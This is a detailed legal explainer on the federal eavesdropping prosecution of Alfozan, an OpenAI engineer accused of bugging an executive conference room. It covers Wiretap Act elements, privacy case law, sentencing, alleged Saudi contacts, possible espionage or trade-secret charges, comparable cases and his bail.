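Prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" Alfozan "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend". They added that he did this without telling anyone at OpenAI. The passage appears in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), by Focal News, a small San Francisco site. The article's direct quotations are more reliable than its own summary, because it wrongly describes the 5 October footage as showing Alfozan planting the device. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) makes the same mistake.

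The word "many" allows for the possibility that Alfozan took part in some of the recorded meetings, and federal law generally treats recording one's own conversation more leniently than bugging other people's. No report lists the meetings or says how many he attended. Those in the executive conference room are the most likely to have taken place without him, because he allegedly had no authority to join meetings there. Prosecutors could use calendars, door records, accounts from people who were present, or the lack of his voice on the audio to show that he was absent, but it is not public which of these they used.

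The reports give only a rough idea of the subjects. Techkoll, relaying the New York Times, mentions meetings about customers and AI safety, as well as a briefing for a foreign government. Jagran describes at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government that prosecutors did not identify. The briefing and this meeting are probably the same event. Neither account suggests that the government was Saudi Arabia's, and Alfozan's being Saudi is not a good reason to assume it was.

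OpenAI also says some of the recorded conversations are covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Prosecutors often give such material to a separate team so that the people running the case don't see it. The privilege claim could slow the review of the files and limit what prosecutors can say about them in public.

### Transcripts, uploads and photographs

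Focal News reports that investigators found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, and that Alfozan had sorted the material by date and content. This would mean he wanted to find things in it later, which would rule out the idea that the files were the forgotten output of an experiment with a circuit board. It would not show what he wanted to find, or for whom.

The accounts don't name the transcription software. Some programs run entirely on a laptop, while others send the audio to a company's servers. If this one used a server, the recordings would have left the computer even if Alfozan never gave them to anyone. The company's records might then show when each transcript was made and from which user account, which would help establish who was transcribing the recordings.

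Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). The public description doesn't identify the uploaded files, which could have been recordings, transcripts, the photographs or something else. Uploading files to one's own account is a normal way to back them up, but it also means another person could open them with a link or a password.

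Jagran reports that on 5 October Alfozan photographed every page of confidential documents about a strategic partnership between OpenAI and another company. Techkoll describes what seems to be the same material as a term sheet, a short document setting out the main terms of a deal. That same day, OpenAI's hidden camera filmed a man looking behind the conference-room television, and Alfozan left his bag in the printer room. No report says whether he got the documents from the printer room or somewhere else, or whether his job allowed him to see them.

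The photographs are not evidence that anyone recorded a conversation, and the single charge against Alfozan concerns only oral communications. They help prosecutors mainly by suggesting an interest in OpenAI's confidential business that was not limited to conversations. An employee working on the partnership would have a better explanation for the photographs than one who was not.

### The dispute over trade secrets

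Prosecutors wrote that many of the recordings "involve discussions of what may be trade secrets". Techkoll, citing Bloomberg, makes the stronger claim that prosecutors think Alfozan probably captured trade secrets. The direct quotation is the better guide, and it is more cautious. Prosecutors presumably rely on OpenAI to tell them which conversations qualify, and the company has good reason to count many of them.

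Rizk said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, but he wasn't responding to their account of the audio. Slashdot's extract from CNBC shows that he made the statement in a motion filed the week before the hearing, and that prosecutors described the recordings in their response to that motion. No published account has him denying that the recordings exist, disputing what is on them, or offering an innocent reason for having them.

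Prosecutors replied that his motion "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete". They did not withdraw the admission, at least in the published extracts. Both positions can be true, because a recording may contain a trade secret without evidence that the person who made it meant to use or sell the secret. If prosecutors had already gone through the audio when they made the admission, it is a real concession about how little the recordings prove. If they had not, the admission was out of date by 23 November.

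The next day, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He was talking about espionage, and the remark does not mean he doubted the recordings were real.

### Did anyone else receive a recording?

Nobody has publicly alleged that a recording reached a third party. In the 23 November filing, prosecutors said they were still investigating whether Alfozan had shared the recordings with anyone, according to Jagran. They have described his WhatsApp conversations with Saudi officials in some detail, but those conversations are not evidence that he sent the officials any audio.

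The Dropbox account may be the best place to look. Storage services usually keep records of shared links and connections to an account, and investigators can get them with a warrant. If the only connections were Alfozan's own, that would be evidence against his having shared recordings through Dropbox, though he could have used another service or handed over a memory card.

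## What must prosecutors prove under the Wiretap Act?

To convict Alfozan of the one offence he faces, prosecutors would have to prove that he intentionally used a device, or tried to use one, to intercept other people's private speech, and that this had one of several links to interstate commerce. They would not have to show that the first device recorded anything or that anybody else received a recording.

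The charge almost certainly falls under section 2511(1)(b) of Title 18, the main collection of federal criminal laws. Paragraph (b) covers the use of devices, and the US Department of Justice's wording of the charge follows it almost exactly. The preceding paragraph, 2511(1)(a), applies to anyone who "intentionally intercepts, endeavors to intercept" a communication, according to the US Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Press summaries tend to omit attempts, which the law also covers. 凤凰网 calls the offence intercepting oral communications, and KQED writes that Alfozan is accused of using a device "to record communications".

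The two paragraphs overlap because Congress was unsure of its powers when it passed the Act in 1968. States normally deal with local crime, and one person bugging another's office can be entirely local. Paragraph (b) avoids this problem by requiring a link to interstate commerce, which Congress clearly may regulate. Prosecutors who use paragraph (b) must also prove that link, but their case is safer from a constitutional challenge.

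### Intent and motive

Since 1986, the Act has required an "intentional" act. The Senate committee that worked on the change explained that the act had to be the person's conscious objective, and that the reason for it did not matter. A person whose phone accidentally starts recording in a pocket therefore commits no offence. Bugging a room is the same offence whether the person does it out of nosiness or for a foreign government.

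Prosecutors do not have to prove theft or spying, because neither is an element of this offence. Much of the public argument about Alfozan has nevertheless been about motive, and the US Attorney in San Francisco spoke of prosecuting people who "seek to steal our technology". Prosecutors may still offer evidence of motive, since a jury will more readily believe that someone planted a bug if it understands why.

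Alfozan's first lawyer left room to argue that he had a less serious motive. Such a motive could help him with bail or sentencing, but it would not be a defense if he meant to capture other people's conversations.

### What counts as a device and an interception

Section 2510 of the Act, as published on the federal government's govinfo site, defines a device as anything that "can be used to intercept" a communication, with exceptions for ordinary telephone equipment and hearing aids. A phone qualifies, and so does a $14 hobbyist's board with a microphone. Section 2512 separately bans making or possessing equipment, but only if it is "primarily useful" for secret interception. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan under that section, and a board sold openly to developers would not fit it easily, at least before someone had programmed and disguised it.

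Intercepting a communication means using a device to acquire its contents, whether by hearing them or in some other way. "Contents" covers the substance or meaning of what people said, so a recording of only background noise is not an interception. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in San Francisco, held in *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992) that silent video is also outside the definition. OpenAI's own hidden camera therefore did not violate the Act if it recorded only pictures.

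Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone listened to a recording. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Jacobson v. Rose* (1978) that recording a conversation is itself an interception, and in *Noel v. Hall* (2009) that playing the recording later is not a new one. If the first device saved an executive's voice to its memory card, the interception was complete at that moment, whether or not anyone decrypts the card.

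### What "endeavour" means

The best-known court decisions on the word "endeavour" come from obstruction of justice law, which also uses it. In *United States v. Russell* (1921), which concerned an approach to a prospective juror's wife, the Supreme Court read the word as covering "any effort or essay" (an old word for a try) to do the forbidden thing. The Court said that by choosing this word Congress had avoided the technicalities of the law of attempt. An attempt usually requires a substantial step towards the crime, and lawyers can dispute which steps are substantial.

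*Osborn v. United States* (1966) is a closer parallel to a bug that fails. Osborn, a lawyer, asked a Nashville policeman to bribe a prospective juror. The policeman was secretly working for the government and never approached the juror, so the plan could not have succeeded. The Supreme Court still upheld the conviction. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), another obstruction case, the Court added that an act must have the natural and probable effect of interfering with justice, though it need not succeed. Hiding a working recorder in a busy meeting room would easily pass a similar test, since its natural and probable effect is to record meetings.

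A judge could in principle read "endeavour" more narrowly in the Wiretap Act, which has a different purpose. But juries have also convicted people of endeavouring under this Act, most famously after Watergate. In June 1972, police arrested five men with bugging equipment in the Democratic Party's offices. In January 1973, a jury convicted G. Gordon Liddy and James McCord of several crimes, including endeavouring to intercept oral communications there.

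The exact scope of "endeavour" hardly matters for the device behind the television, because plugging a recorder into a power source in someone else's meeting room is a substantial step on any view. It would matter more if prosecutors had only the earlier evidence. Asking a chatbot how to build a recorder takes some effort, but it is far from using one, and a court might well call it preparation. The second device falls between the two, since carrying a recorder to work in a bag could be an endeavour if the person was on the way to install it, but might not be otherwise.

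### When people in a meeting can expect privacy

For speech to count as an oral communication, the speaker must expect privacy "under circumstances justifying such expectation". A court asks whether the people in the room expected privacy and whether that expectation was reasonable. The US Department of Justice's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, a page from its manual for prosecutors, gives examples from the Act's legislative history. People can normally expect privacy at home or in an office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A trespasser cannot expect it either. The trespasser rule applies to the person speaking, so it would not help someone who entered a room without permission to record others.

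Courts have applied the Act to offices several times. In *United States v. McIntyre* (1978), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of police officers who had bugged an assistant chief's office, reasoning that an office need not be sealed to give its occupant some privacy. In *Walker v. Darby* (1990), a postal worker sued over alleged eavesdropping by his supervisors. The Eleventh Circuit said that an employee may accept that a colleague at the next desk can overhear a remark and still reasonably expect that nobody is listening electronically from another part of the building. By contrast, the Seventh Circuit found in *In re John Doe Trader Number One* (1990) that a trader speaking on the crowded floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had no justified expectation of privacy.

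An executive conference room that only a few people could book is far more private than a trading floor. The defence could look for evidence that OpenAI used software to record and transcribe meetings there, or told employees that it may monitor its own systems, as many companies do. If so, its executives may have expected some kind of recording. I doubt this argument would succeed, because someone who agrees to the company's note-taking software has not accepted a colleague's hidden microphone, and visitors from governments or other businesses may never have agreed to any recording or monitoring.

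### The link to interstate commerce

Paragraph (b) lists several possible links, and prosecutors need to prove only one. *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications*, an archived copy of the Act, lists devices attached to a wire or cable "used in wire communication" and devices that transmit communications by radio. It also lists devices that the user knows, or has reason to know, came wholly or partly through the mail or across a state or national border. Paragraph (b) also covers any use of a device on the premises of a business whose operations affect interstate or foreign commerce, or to obtain information about such a business.

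The cable link fits poorly because it covers lines that carry calls, and a television's USB port is not one. Radio fits better. The chatbot user allegedly asked for live listening and "browser access and controls", so whoever built the device probably wanted it to send sound wirelessly. Prosecutors would still need evidence that it did, or that someone was trying to make it do so.

Prosecutors are unlikely to bother, because the device's presence on business premises is enough. OpenAI sells its products across the US and abroad, and staff found the device in its office. The board also came from a company in Shenzhen, but to rely on that, prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan knew or had reason to know it had crossed a border.

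### Recording a meeting you attend

Federal law usually lets people record their own conversations. Under section 2511(2)(d), a private person may intercept a communication if they are a party to it or one of the parties has agreed beforehand. The other parties do not have to know.

The permission does not apply if the person records "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong that someone can sue over, such as a breach of confidence. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic company and secretly recorded video and audio of her co-workers. The Ninth Circuit held that this exception depends on the intended use of the recording. It covers recording a conversation in order to blackmail someone, but not recording it for a lawful purpose, even if the recording itself breaks some other law.

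California is stricter. Section 632 of its Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without every party's consent, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both. Under the state Supreme Court's test, a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The people recorded can also sue. An employee in San Francisco who secretly records a private meeting with the boss may therefore break state law while complying with federal law. Alfozan faces a federal charge, so California's rule would not decide his case. After *Sussman*, prosecutors could not overcome the federal permission just by showing that a recording was illegal in California.

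### Three worked cases

Suppose an employee tapes a voice recorder under a conference table, leaves before a budget meeting starts and collects it in the evening. This meets every element of the offense because the employee intentionally used a device to record what people said behind a closed door, at a business that sells across state lines. The participant rule doesn't protect the employee, who was not in the meeting and had no consent from anyone in it. This is a clear violation, and the employee would be just as guilty after deleting the file without playing it.

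If the employee was instead invited to the meeting and recorded it on a phone in a jacket pocket, the same elements are present, since the phone is a device and the others did not expect it to be recording. But federal law allows the recording because the employee took part, unless the employee planned to use it for a crime or a tort. California law probably does not allow it. If the employee leaves the phone recording on the table and goes home while the others keep talking, federal law stops allowing the recording, because the employee is no longer a party to the conversation.

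If a hidden recorder's battery dies before anyone enters the room, there is no interception, because the device acquired nothing. But the employee still tried to use it to intercept a meeting, which is enough under paragraph (b). A defence lawyer might argue that a recorder with a broken microphone is not a "device" because it is not something that "can be used to intercept" anything. *Osborn* suggests that courts would probably reject this argument, which is even weaker for a flat battery, since anyone can replace one. The answer changes if the employee knew that the recorder was dead and hid it as a joke, because there was then no intention to intercept.

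### How the elements fit the allegations

| Element | Main allegations | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone hid the board in toilet paper; prompts about live listening and encryption | Little about the person who hid it, much more about whether that was Alfozan |
| Using or trying to use a device | A board with a microphone, plugged in behind a television | Very little |
| Interception | An unreadable card; recordings on Alfozan's computer | Considerable for the first device, but trying is enough |
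| Oral communication | Confidential meetings in a room only executives could book | Little |
| Commerce link | The device was in OpenAI's office | Almost none |

Whoever put the device behind the television very probably committed this offence. It is hard to think of a lawful reason to wrap a live recorder in toilet paper and leave it in a room used for executive meetings. Even an employee trying to expose a weakness in the company's security would have needed consent from at least one person in each conversation. The most contestable question is therefore who put the device there, and the evidence on that comes from the cameras, the chatbot account and the two boards.

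The recordings that prosecutors described in November could both help and complicate their case. They would be strong evidence of what the first device was for, and recordings of meetings that Alfozan did not attend would show actual interception. But the complaint focuses on a device installed on or about 28 September, and most of the recordings are reportedly older. If the charge at trial stays that narrow, the defence could object that the earlier recordings are evidence of separate misconduct. Federal courts allow such evidence to show intent, a plan or identity, as prosecutors would want to do here, but not just to suggest that a defendant has a bad character. Prosecutors could also seek further charges that cover the earlier recordings.

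The defence's best legal argument would concern meetings that Alfozan attended. If he recorded one himself, the participant rule would protect him under federal law unless prosecutors could show that he did so for a criminal or tortious purpose. His motive, otherwise irrelevant to guilt, would then become central. The rule would not protect him for recordings of meetings he did not attend, and prosecutors say there were many.

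Section 2515 further complicates the case because it generally keeps the contents of illegally intercepted conversations out of court. Congress wrote it to protect the victims of interception, so lawyers could dispute how it applies when the alleged eavesdropper is on trial. OpenAI, which says that some of the conversations are legally privileged, may not want a jury to hear them either. Prosecutors could avoid much of this difficulty by proving that the recordings exist without playing them at length, for example through the files' dates and testimony from people who recognised their own meetings.

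### Why five years is not a prediction

The five-year maximum comes from section 2511(4)(a), and the $250,000 maximum fine comes from a separate law that covers serious federal crimes in general. Kanchwala put the five years in a headline. A sentence can be shorter, because the maximum has to cover the worst version of an offence committed by someone with a long criminal record.

Judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which use the facts of a crime to assign it a numbered level that corresponds to a range of months. The guidelines are advisory, and the judge must also consider the defendant's history and the seriousness of the offense. The guideline for eavesdropping starts at level 9, which means four to ten months for someone with no criminal record. It adds three levels if the purpose was commercial advantage or economic gain, which raises the range to ten to sixteen months.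 Other adjustments can raise or lower the range, including a reduction for pleading guilty.

The range could rise much further if the judge found that the eavesdropper's purpose was to commit another crime. Under the guideline, the judge would then use the level for attempting that other crime, if it is higher. For stealing trade secrets, the level depends heavily on the amount of money at stake, and with a company as valuable as OpenAI, that could push the range up to the five-year limit. The judge, not the jury, would normally decide what the purpose was, and would not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dispute over why Alfozan allegedly made the recordings could therefore have little effect on whether a jury convicts him but a very large effect on his sentence.

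In an earlier case from the same federal district, the sentence was far below the maximum. When prosecutors charged Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, the US Department of Justice said he faced up to 20 years for falsifying records, in addition to the penalty for acting as a Saudi agent. A jury convicted him, and he received 42 months, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*.

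## Is there evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia or theft of trade secrets?

Prosecutors have described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan, but they have not publicly produced evidence that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to record OpenAI or received anything from him. Their evidence on trade secrets is somewhat stronger, because they say he kept recordings of confidential meetings and photographed documents about a business deal. He is not charged with spying or theft. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 November that the case still consisted of one count, and no later report mentions another.

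### The messages with a Saudi royal

In a detention memo filed on Sunday 18 October, prosecutors argued for keeping Alfozan in jail until trial. They wrote that he was "in frequent communication via WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi Royal Family" throughout 2025 and 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). If the two were in contact throughout 2025, their communication began before Alfozan joined OpenAI that July, so the royal may simply have been an old acquaintance. Prosecutors did not explain how they knew each other, according to 凤凰网, which summarised a CNBC report on the memo.

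The royal told Alfozan that an AI initiative was starting in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan answered "100". Prosecutors interpret this as agreement, and they are probably right, since "100" is common shorthand for "100 per cent". But it is also an easy reply to an important contact who keeps offering a job.

According to the memo, the royal repeatedly tried to recruit him and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would not leave until his stock vested, when he would own the shares he had been promised. This exchange is more informative than the "100" because it gives an ordinary financial reason for staying at OpenAI and shows that the royal wanted him to leave. Someone running a source inside the company would normally want the source to stay, because he would lose his access when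 he resigned. But a future employer might welcome an engineer who brought inside information, and the quoted messages are consistent with that too.

The latest contact in the memo was on 5 October, the date of the conference-room footage and of the alleged photographs of the partnership documents. The timing looks suspicious, though it would not be surprising if the two men were in frequent contact. Prosecutors quoted a message from May when arguing for detention, and they would presumably have quoted the October one if it had mentioned recordings or documents.

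Prosecutors have not named the royal. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, some of whom run ministries while others have no government post. An offer from a minister would be an approach by the state, whereas one from a prince who invests in technology might be private business.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan had contacts with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, which handles technology policy. Because a ministry is clearly part of the government, these contacts could matter more legally than the royal's messages. But a ministry trying to build an AI industry has good reason to talk to Saudi engineers in San Francisco, and such conversations are lawful if they are about jobs or policy.

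Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, during the three weeks in which somebody was allegedly recording OpenAI's meetings. According to ABC News, it listed jobs such as finding an apartment and getting a Saudi passport for Alfozan's son. This suggests that Alfozan was planning to live in Saudi Arabia, at least for a while. The timing gives prosecutors a plausible motive, since a person about to change employers might want to take information along, but it does not show that a new employer had asked for the information.

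### His venture-capital work

Alfozan was a venture partner at Raed Ventures, a Saudi venture-capital firm, according to 凤凰网. Venture partners usually help a firm find and assess start-ups, often part-time alongside a main job elsewhere. The reports do not cover his duties or pay there, or whether OpenAI knew about the role.

A Saudi prince joined the same firm, Raed Ventures, as a venture partner in 2025. Prosecutors did not name him in the memo or connect the unnamed royal in the messages with the firm. They have not accused the firm of anything.

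Alfozan's venture capital role could innocently explain some of his contacts, because people in that field are expected to know investors and officials. He might also have had a commercial motive, since OpenAI's plans could be valuable to someone who invests in technology companies, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged one.

### Recruitment, sympathy and direction

Prosecutors allege that the messages show recruitment for a job, and they suggest, through their reading of the "100", that Alfozan sympathized with Saudi Arabia. They do not allege in any filing the press has described that the Saudi government directed him. 凤凰网 notes that the October memo did not indicate that the royal had told Alfozan to install the device or steal information.

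Deccan Chronicle ran a Reuters story under the title *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026), which a reader could easily take to mean that Saudi Arabia had backed the bugging. The help that prosecutors described came after Alfozan's arrest, when Saudi officials arranged plane tickets for his family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his bail. Governments often help citizens arrested abroad, but this help was unusually generous, and investigators would reasonably want to know why.

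The Saudi government had not responded to requests for comment by 19 October, according to One News Page's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of device plot linked to Saudi royal* (2026). The consulate's letter about bail is the only official Saudi statement in the published accounts, and it did not address whether the allegations were true.

By 18 October, prosecutors had messages going back to 2025 and were trying to persuade a judge that Alfozan was dangerous to release. Their best evidence would have been an instruction to record OpenAI, but they quoted a job offer instead, so they probably had not found such an instruction in the messages they had read. This is moderately strong evidence that nobody explicitly directed him over WhatsApp. It is weaker evidence against direction by other means, because people can talk in person or delete messages, and the government sometimes withholds intelligence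 from public filings to protect its sources.

### What further charges would require

Prosecutors warned in the memo that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges". Such warnings are common in detention arguments because a defendant who expects a longer sentence has more reason to flee. Three federal offences would fit the government's suspicions, and each requires evidence that the eavesdropping charge does not.

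Section 951 of Title 18 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years. The law defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The work does not have to be spying and can be an otherwise legal errand, but the law exempts diplomats and people engaged in legal commercial transactions.

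In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), a case about alleged work for Turkey, the Fourth Circuit explained that an agent must do more than share a foreign government's goals or act in parallel with it. That ruling does not bind judges in San Francisco, but it follows closely from the wording of the law. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence that Alfozan agreed to take direction from a Saudi official or someone acting for the Saudi government. Agreeing to work for a Saudi company in Riyadh would not qualify, because the law covers acts in the United States.

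A person commits economic espionage under section 1831 by knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or "foreign instrumentality". The latter includes a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. The benefit does not have to be financial. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years.

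An engineer who copies secrets to benefit a foreign government can be guilty of this offence even if that government never asked for them, so the job offer matters more here than it would for a charge of acting as an agent. If the AI initiative belonged to the Saudi state, and Alfozan meant to bring OpenAI's secrets with him, prosecutors could argue that he intended to benefit a foreign government. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025, but prosecutors have not publicly said which initiative the royal had in mind. There is also no reported evidence that Alfozan planned to use the recordings there.

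Theft of trade secrets under Section 1832 does not require any foreign connection. Prosecutors must show that the defendant took a trade secret intending to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that this would injure the owner. The person who benefits can be the defendant, so the benefit requirement would be met if Alfozan meant to use OpenAI's secrets to advance his own career. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

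Both trade-secret offences depend on what the information was. A trade secret can be technical or commercial, and it doesn't have to be written down, so a conversation can contain one. But the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people don't know it. OpenAI could cite the restricted room as one of those steps. A discussion of customers might reveal prices or contract terms that a competitor would pay to know. A meeting about AI safety might contain nothing of commercial value, even if its release would be embarrassing. The partnership documents that Alfozan allegedly photographed could plausibly qualify, particularly if the deal was not yet public.

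OpenAI said after the arrest that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. These include some of the most valuable things he could have taken. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to develop it. The statement did not cover business plans or the contents of meetings, and OpenAI made it about six weeks before prosecutors publicly described the recordings on his computer.

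Prosecutors could charge Alfozan with attempted theft of trade secrets if they could prove that he intended to steal them, even if they could not prove that he obtained a real one. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that an attempt charge does not require the information to be a real trade secret. The case involved an undercover operation, and the court did not want prosecutors to have to disclose genuine secrets to convict someone of trying to steal them. Charging Alfozan with attempt would still require evidence of his purpose, and the public evidence is weakest on that point.

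A grand jury could add any of these offences to the existing case by issuing a new indictment. Constantin reports that the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, so a late addition might delay it. Prosecutors could also bring a separate case after the trial, generally within five years of the offence. An acquittal for eavesdropping would not normally prevent this, because the offences have different elements.

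### The dispute over the espionage theory

Alfozan's lawyer David Rizk wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. The defence had incomplete information at the time. At a hearing on 17 November, District Judge Vince Chhabria said he was worried that Alfozan's lawyers were not getting all the evidence they should, according to Constantin. Prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. Rizk's claim did not depend on those reports, because he was describing what prosecutors had told him. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, which is fair, since searching hundreds of audio files and tracing cloud storage takes time. But a continuing investigation is not evidence of theft, and the FBI had by then been working on the case for more than a month.

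Constantin reports that prosecutors also opposed the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but does not give their reasons. If the recordings contain OpenAI's trade secrets, one concern would be sending them to a competitor's servers.

After his "no spy story" remark at the bail hearing on 24 November, Judge Tse added, "The government doesn't have that." This matters because Tse had previously sided with prosecutors. On 19 October, after prosecutors cited Alfozan's contact with the royal, Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He evidently thought the Saudi contacts gave Alfozan somewhere to go, without treating them as proof of spying.

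The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. That claim goes further than the judge's quoted words. The same article describes messages with Saudi officials and flights the Saudi government booked, which are evidence of ties, though not of espionage. Judge Tse was deciding whether Alfozan could safely wait for trial at home, so his remark does not prevent prosecutors from bringing a spying charge if they find more evidence.

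### Evidence in earlier cases

Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, was also accused of betraying the technology company he worked for. But prosecutors in his case knew that his contact was the head of Mohammed bin Salman's private office. They showed that Abouammo had looked up private account details of people who criticised the Saudi royal family. They also traced what he received, including a luxury watch and payments of $100,000 at a time into a bank account in Lebanon.

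Those payments and searches gave the jury a reason to infer an arrangement. Prosecutors have not reported that anyone paid Alfozan for information, asked him for it, or received it from him. The only money mentioned in the quoted messages is his OpenAI stock. If he had been secretly working for a Saudi official, there might be a record of payments, but investigators could also find that he expected a job later as his reward.

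The Ninth Circuit upheld Abouammo's convictions in 2024. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for falsifying a document he had created at his home in Seattle. That question does not affect his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent.

A case from February 2026 is more relevant to trade secrets. Prosecutors in the same district announced an indictment accusing three people of stealing trade secrets, including information about processor security. The defendants are the sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, both former Google engineers, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another technology company. Prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali moved hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform. They also say she photographed her husband's work screen the night before a trip to Iran, and that a device linked to her opened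 the photographs while she was there. All three are presumed innocent.

Alfozan's case is similar in that he allegedly photographed confidential documents a week before a booked flight to Saudi Arabia. But the Ghandali and Khosravi indictment identifies particular technology as trade secrets and traces some of it to another country. Prosecutors have said only that Alfozan's recordings "may" involve trade secrets, and they have not reported that anyone opened his files abroad. Even in the Ghandali and Khosravi case, where prosecutors had evidence about Iran, they charged the three engineers with trade-secret theft and obstruction, not economic espionage.

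The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a closer comparison for economic espionage. Chhabria also presided over that trial. Ding's lawyers said the documents he had copied did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. Alfozan's lawyers could also argue that his recordings do not meet the definition of a trade secret. It would be harder for them to argue that prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law, because secretly recording other people's meetings can be a crime whatever an employer's rules are.

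Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) describes more than 100 documents about Google's AI supercomputers. At the end of the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that there was no evidence he had intended to use the documents to benefit his start-up or the Chinese government, but the jury convicted him of both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had shown that he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. His own words linked the technology he had taken to a foreign government's goals, and prosecutors did not need to prove that officials had told him to take it. Prosecutors have not quoted anything comparable from Alfozan. His "100" was a reply to a message about which country needed him more, and it did not mention OpenAI's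 information.

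## Why was Alfozan jailed and then released on bond?

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would leave for Saudi Arabia before trial. Five weeks later, Tse released him on a $1 million bond. By then, prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with spying or stealing trade secrets, and three friends had agreed to guarantee half the bond. Prosecutors asked a district judge to send him back to jail, and no report of the outcome had appeared by 5 December.

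### The federal bail rules

Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge presumes that a defendant will be released. If a promise to return to court is not enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions, such as a curfew or an ankle monitor, that would reasonably assure the defendant's return and other people's safety. The judge can order detention only if no combination of conditions would do this. Judges still detain most federal defendants, though many of those detained are in immigration or drug cases.

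The Act lets prosecutors ask for detention for certain crimes, including violent ones and serious drug offences, but eavesdropping is not among them. They therefore had to argue that there was a serious risk that Alfozan would flee or obstruct justice. The reports of both hearings are almost entirely about the risk that he would flee.

A judge assessing that risk considers the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's circumstances, including family, work, money and length of residence. The Ninth Circuit treats the strength of the evidence as the least important factor because a bail hearing is not a trial. The chatbot prompts and the matching MAC address therefore matter much less to bail than they will to a jury. Prosecutors must show that flight is more likely than not, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence they would need to detain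 someone as a danger to others.

The Ninth Circuit set the standard for flight risk in *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), a case somewhat like Alfozan's. Motamedi was an Iranian citizen accused of exporting military equipment to Iran without licences. The court overturned an order detaining him. It ruled that judges may consider foreign citizenship, but that it does not settle the question, and that they should resolve doubts in favour of release.

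A bond is a promise to pay if the defendant fails to appear. The standard form in San Francisco, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Setting Conditions of Release and Appearance Bond*, has separate boxes for unsecured bonds, where nobody pays in advance, and bonds secured by a deposit or other property. The Act also lets a judge ask where the money comes from. The judge must refuse it if, because of its source, the risk of losing it would not bring the defendant back to court.

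### Who bought the plane tickets?

Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for the following Monday when agents arrested him on Friday 9 October. Prosecutors wrote that he had planned to fly to Riyadh via Istanbul with his wife and son, according to The Jerusalem Post. They argued that he had been "mere days" from absconding (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

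His lawyers said the couple planned a family trip to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave of roughly two months, and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the recorder was allegedly installed. If so, he did not book the trip because OpenAI had found the device. There are also no reports that he tried to move the flight earlier after 30 September, as a frightened man might have done.

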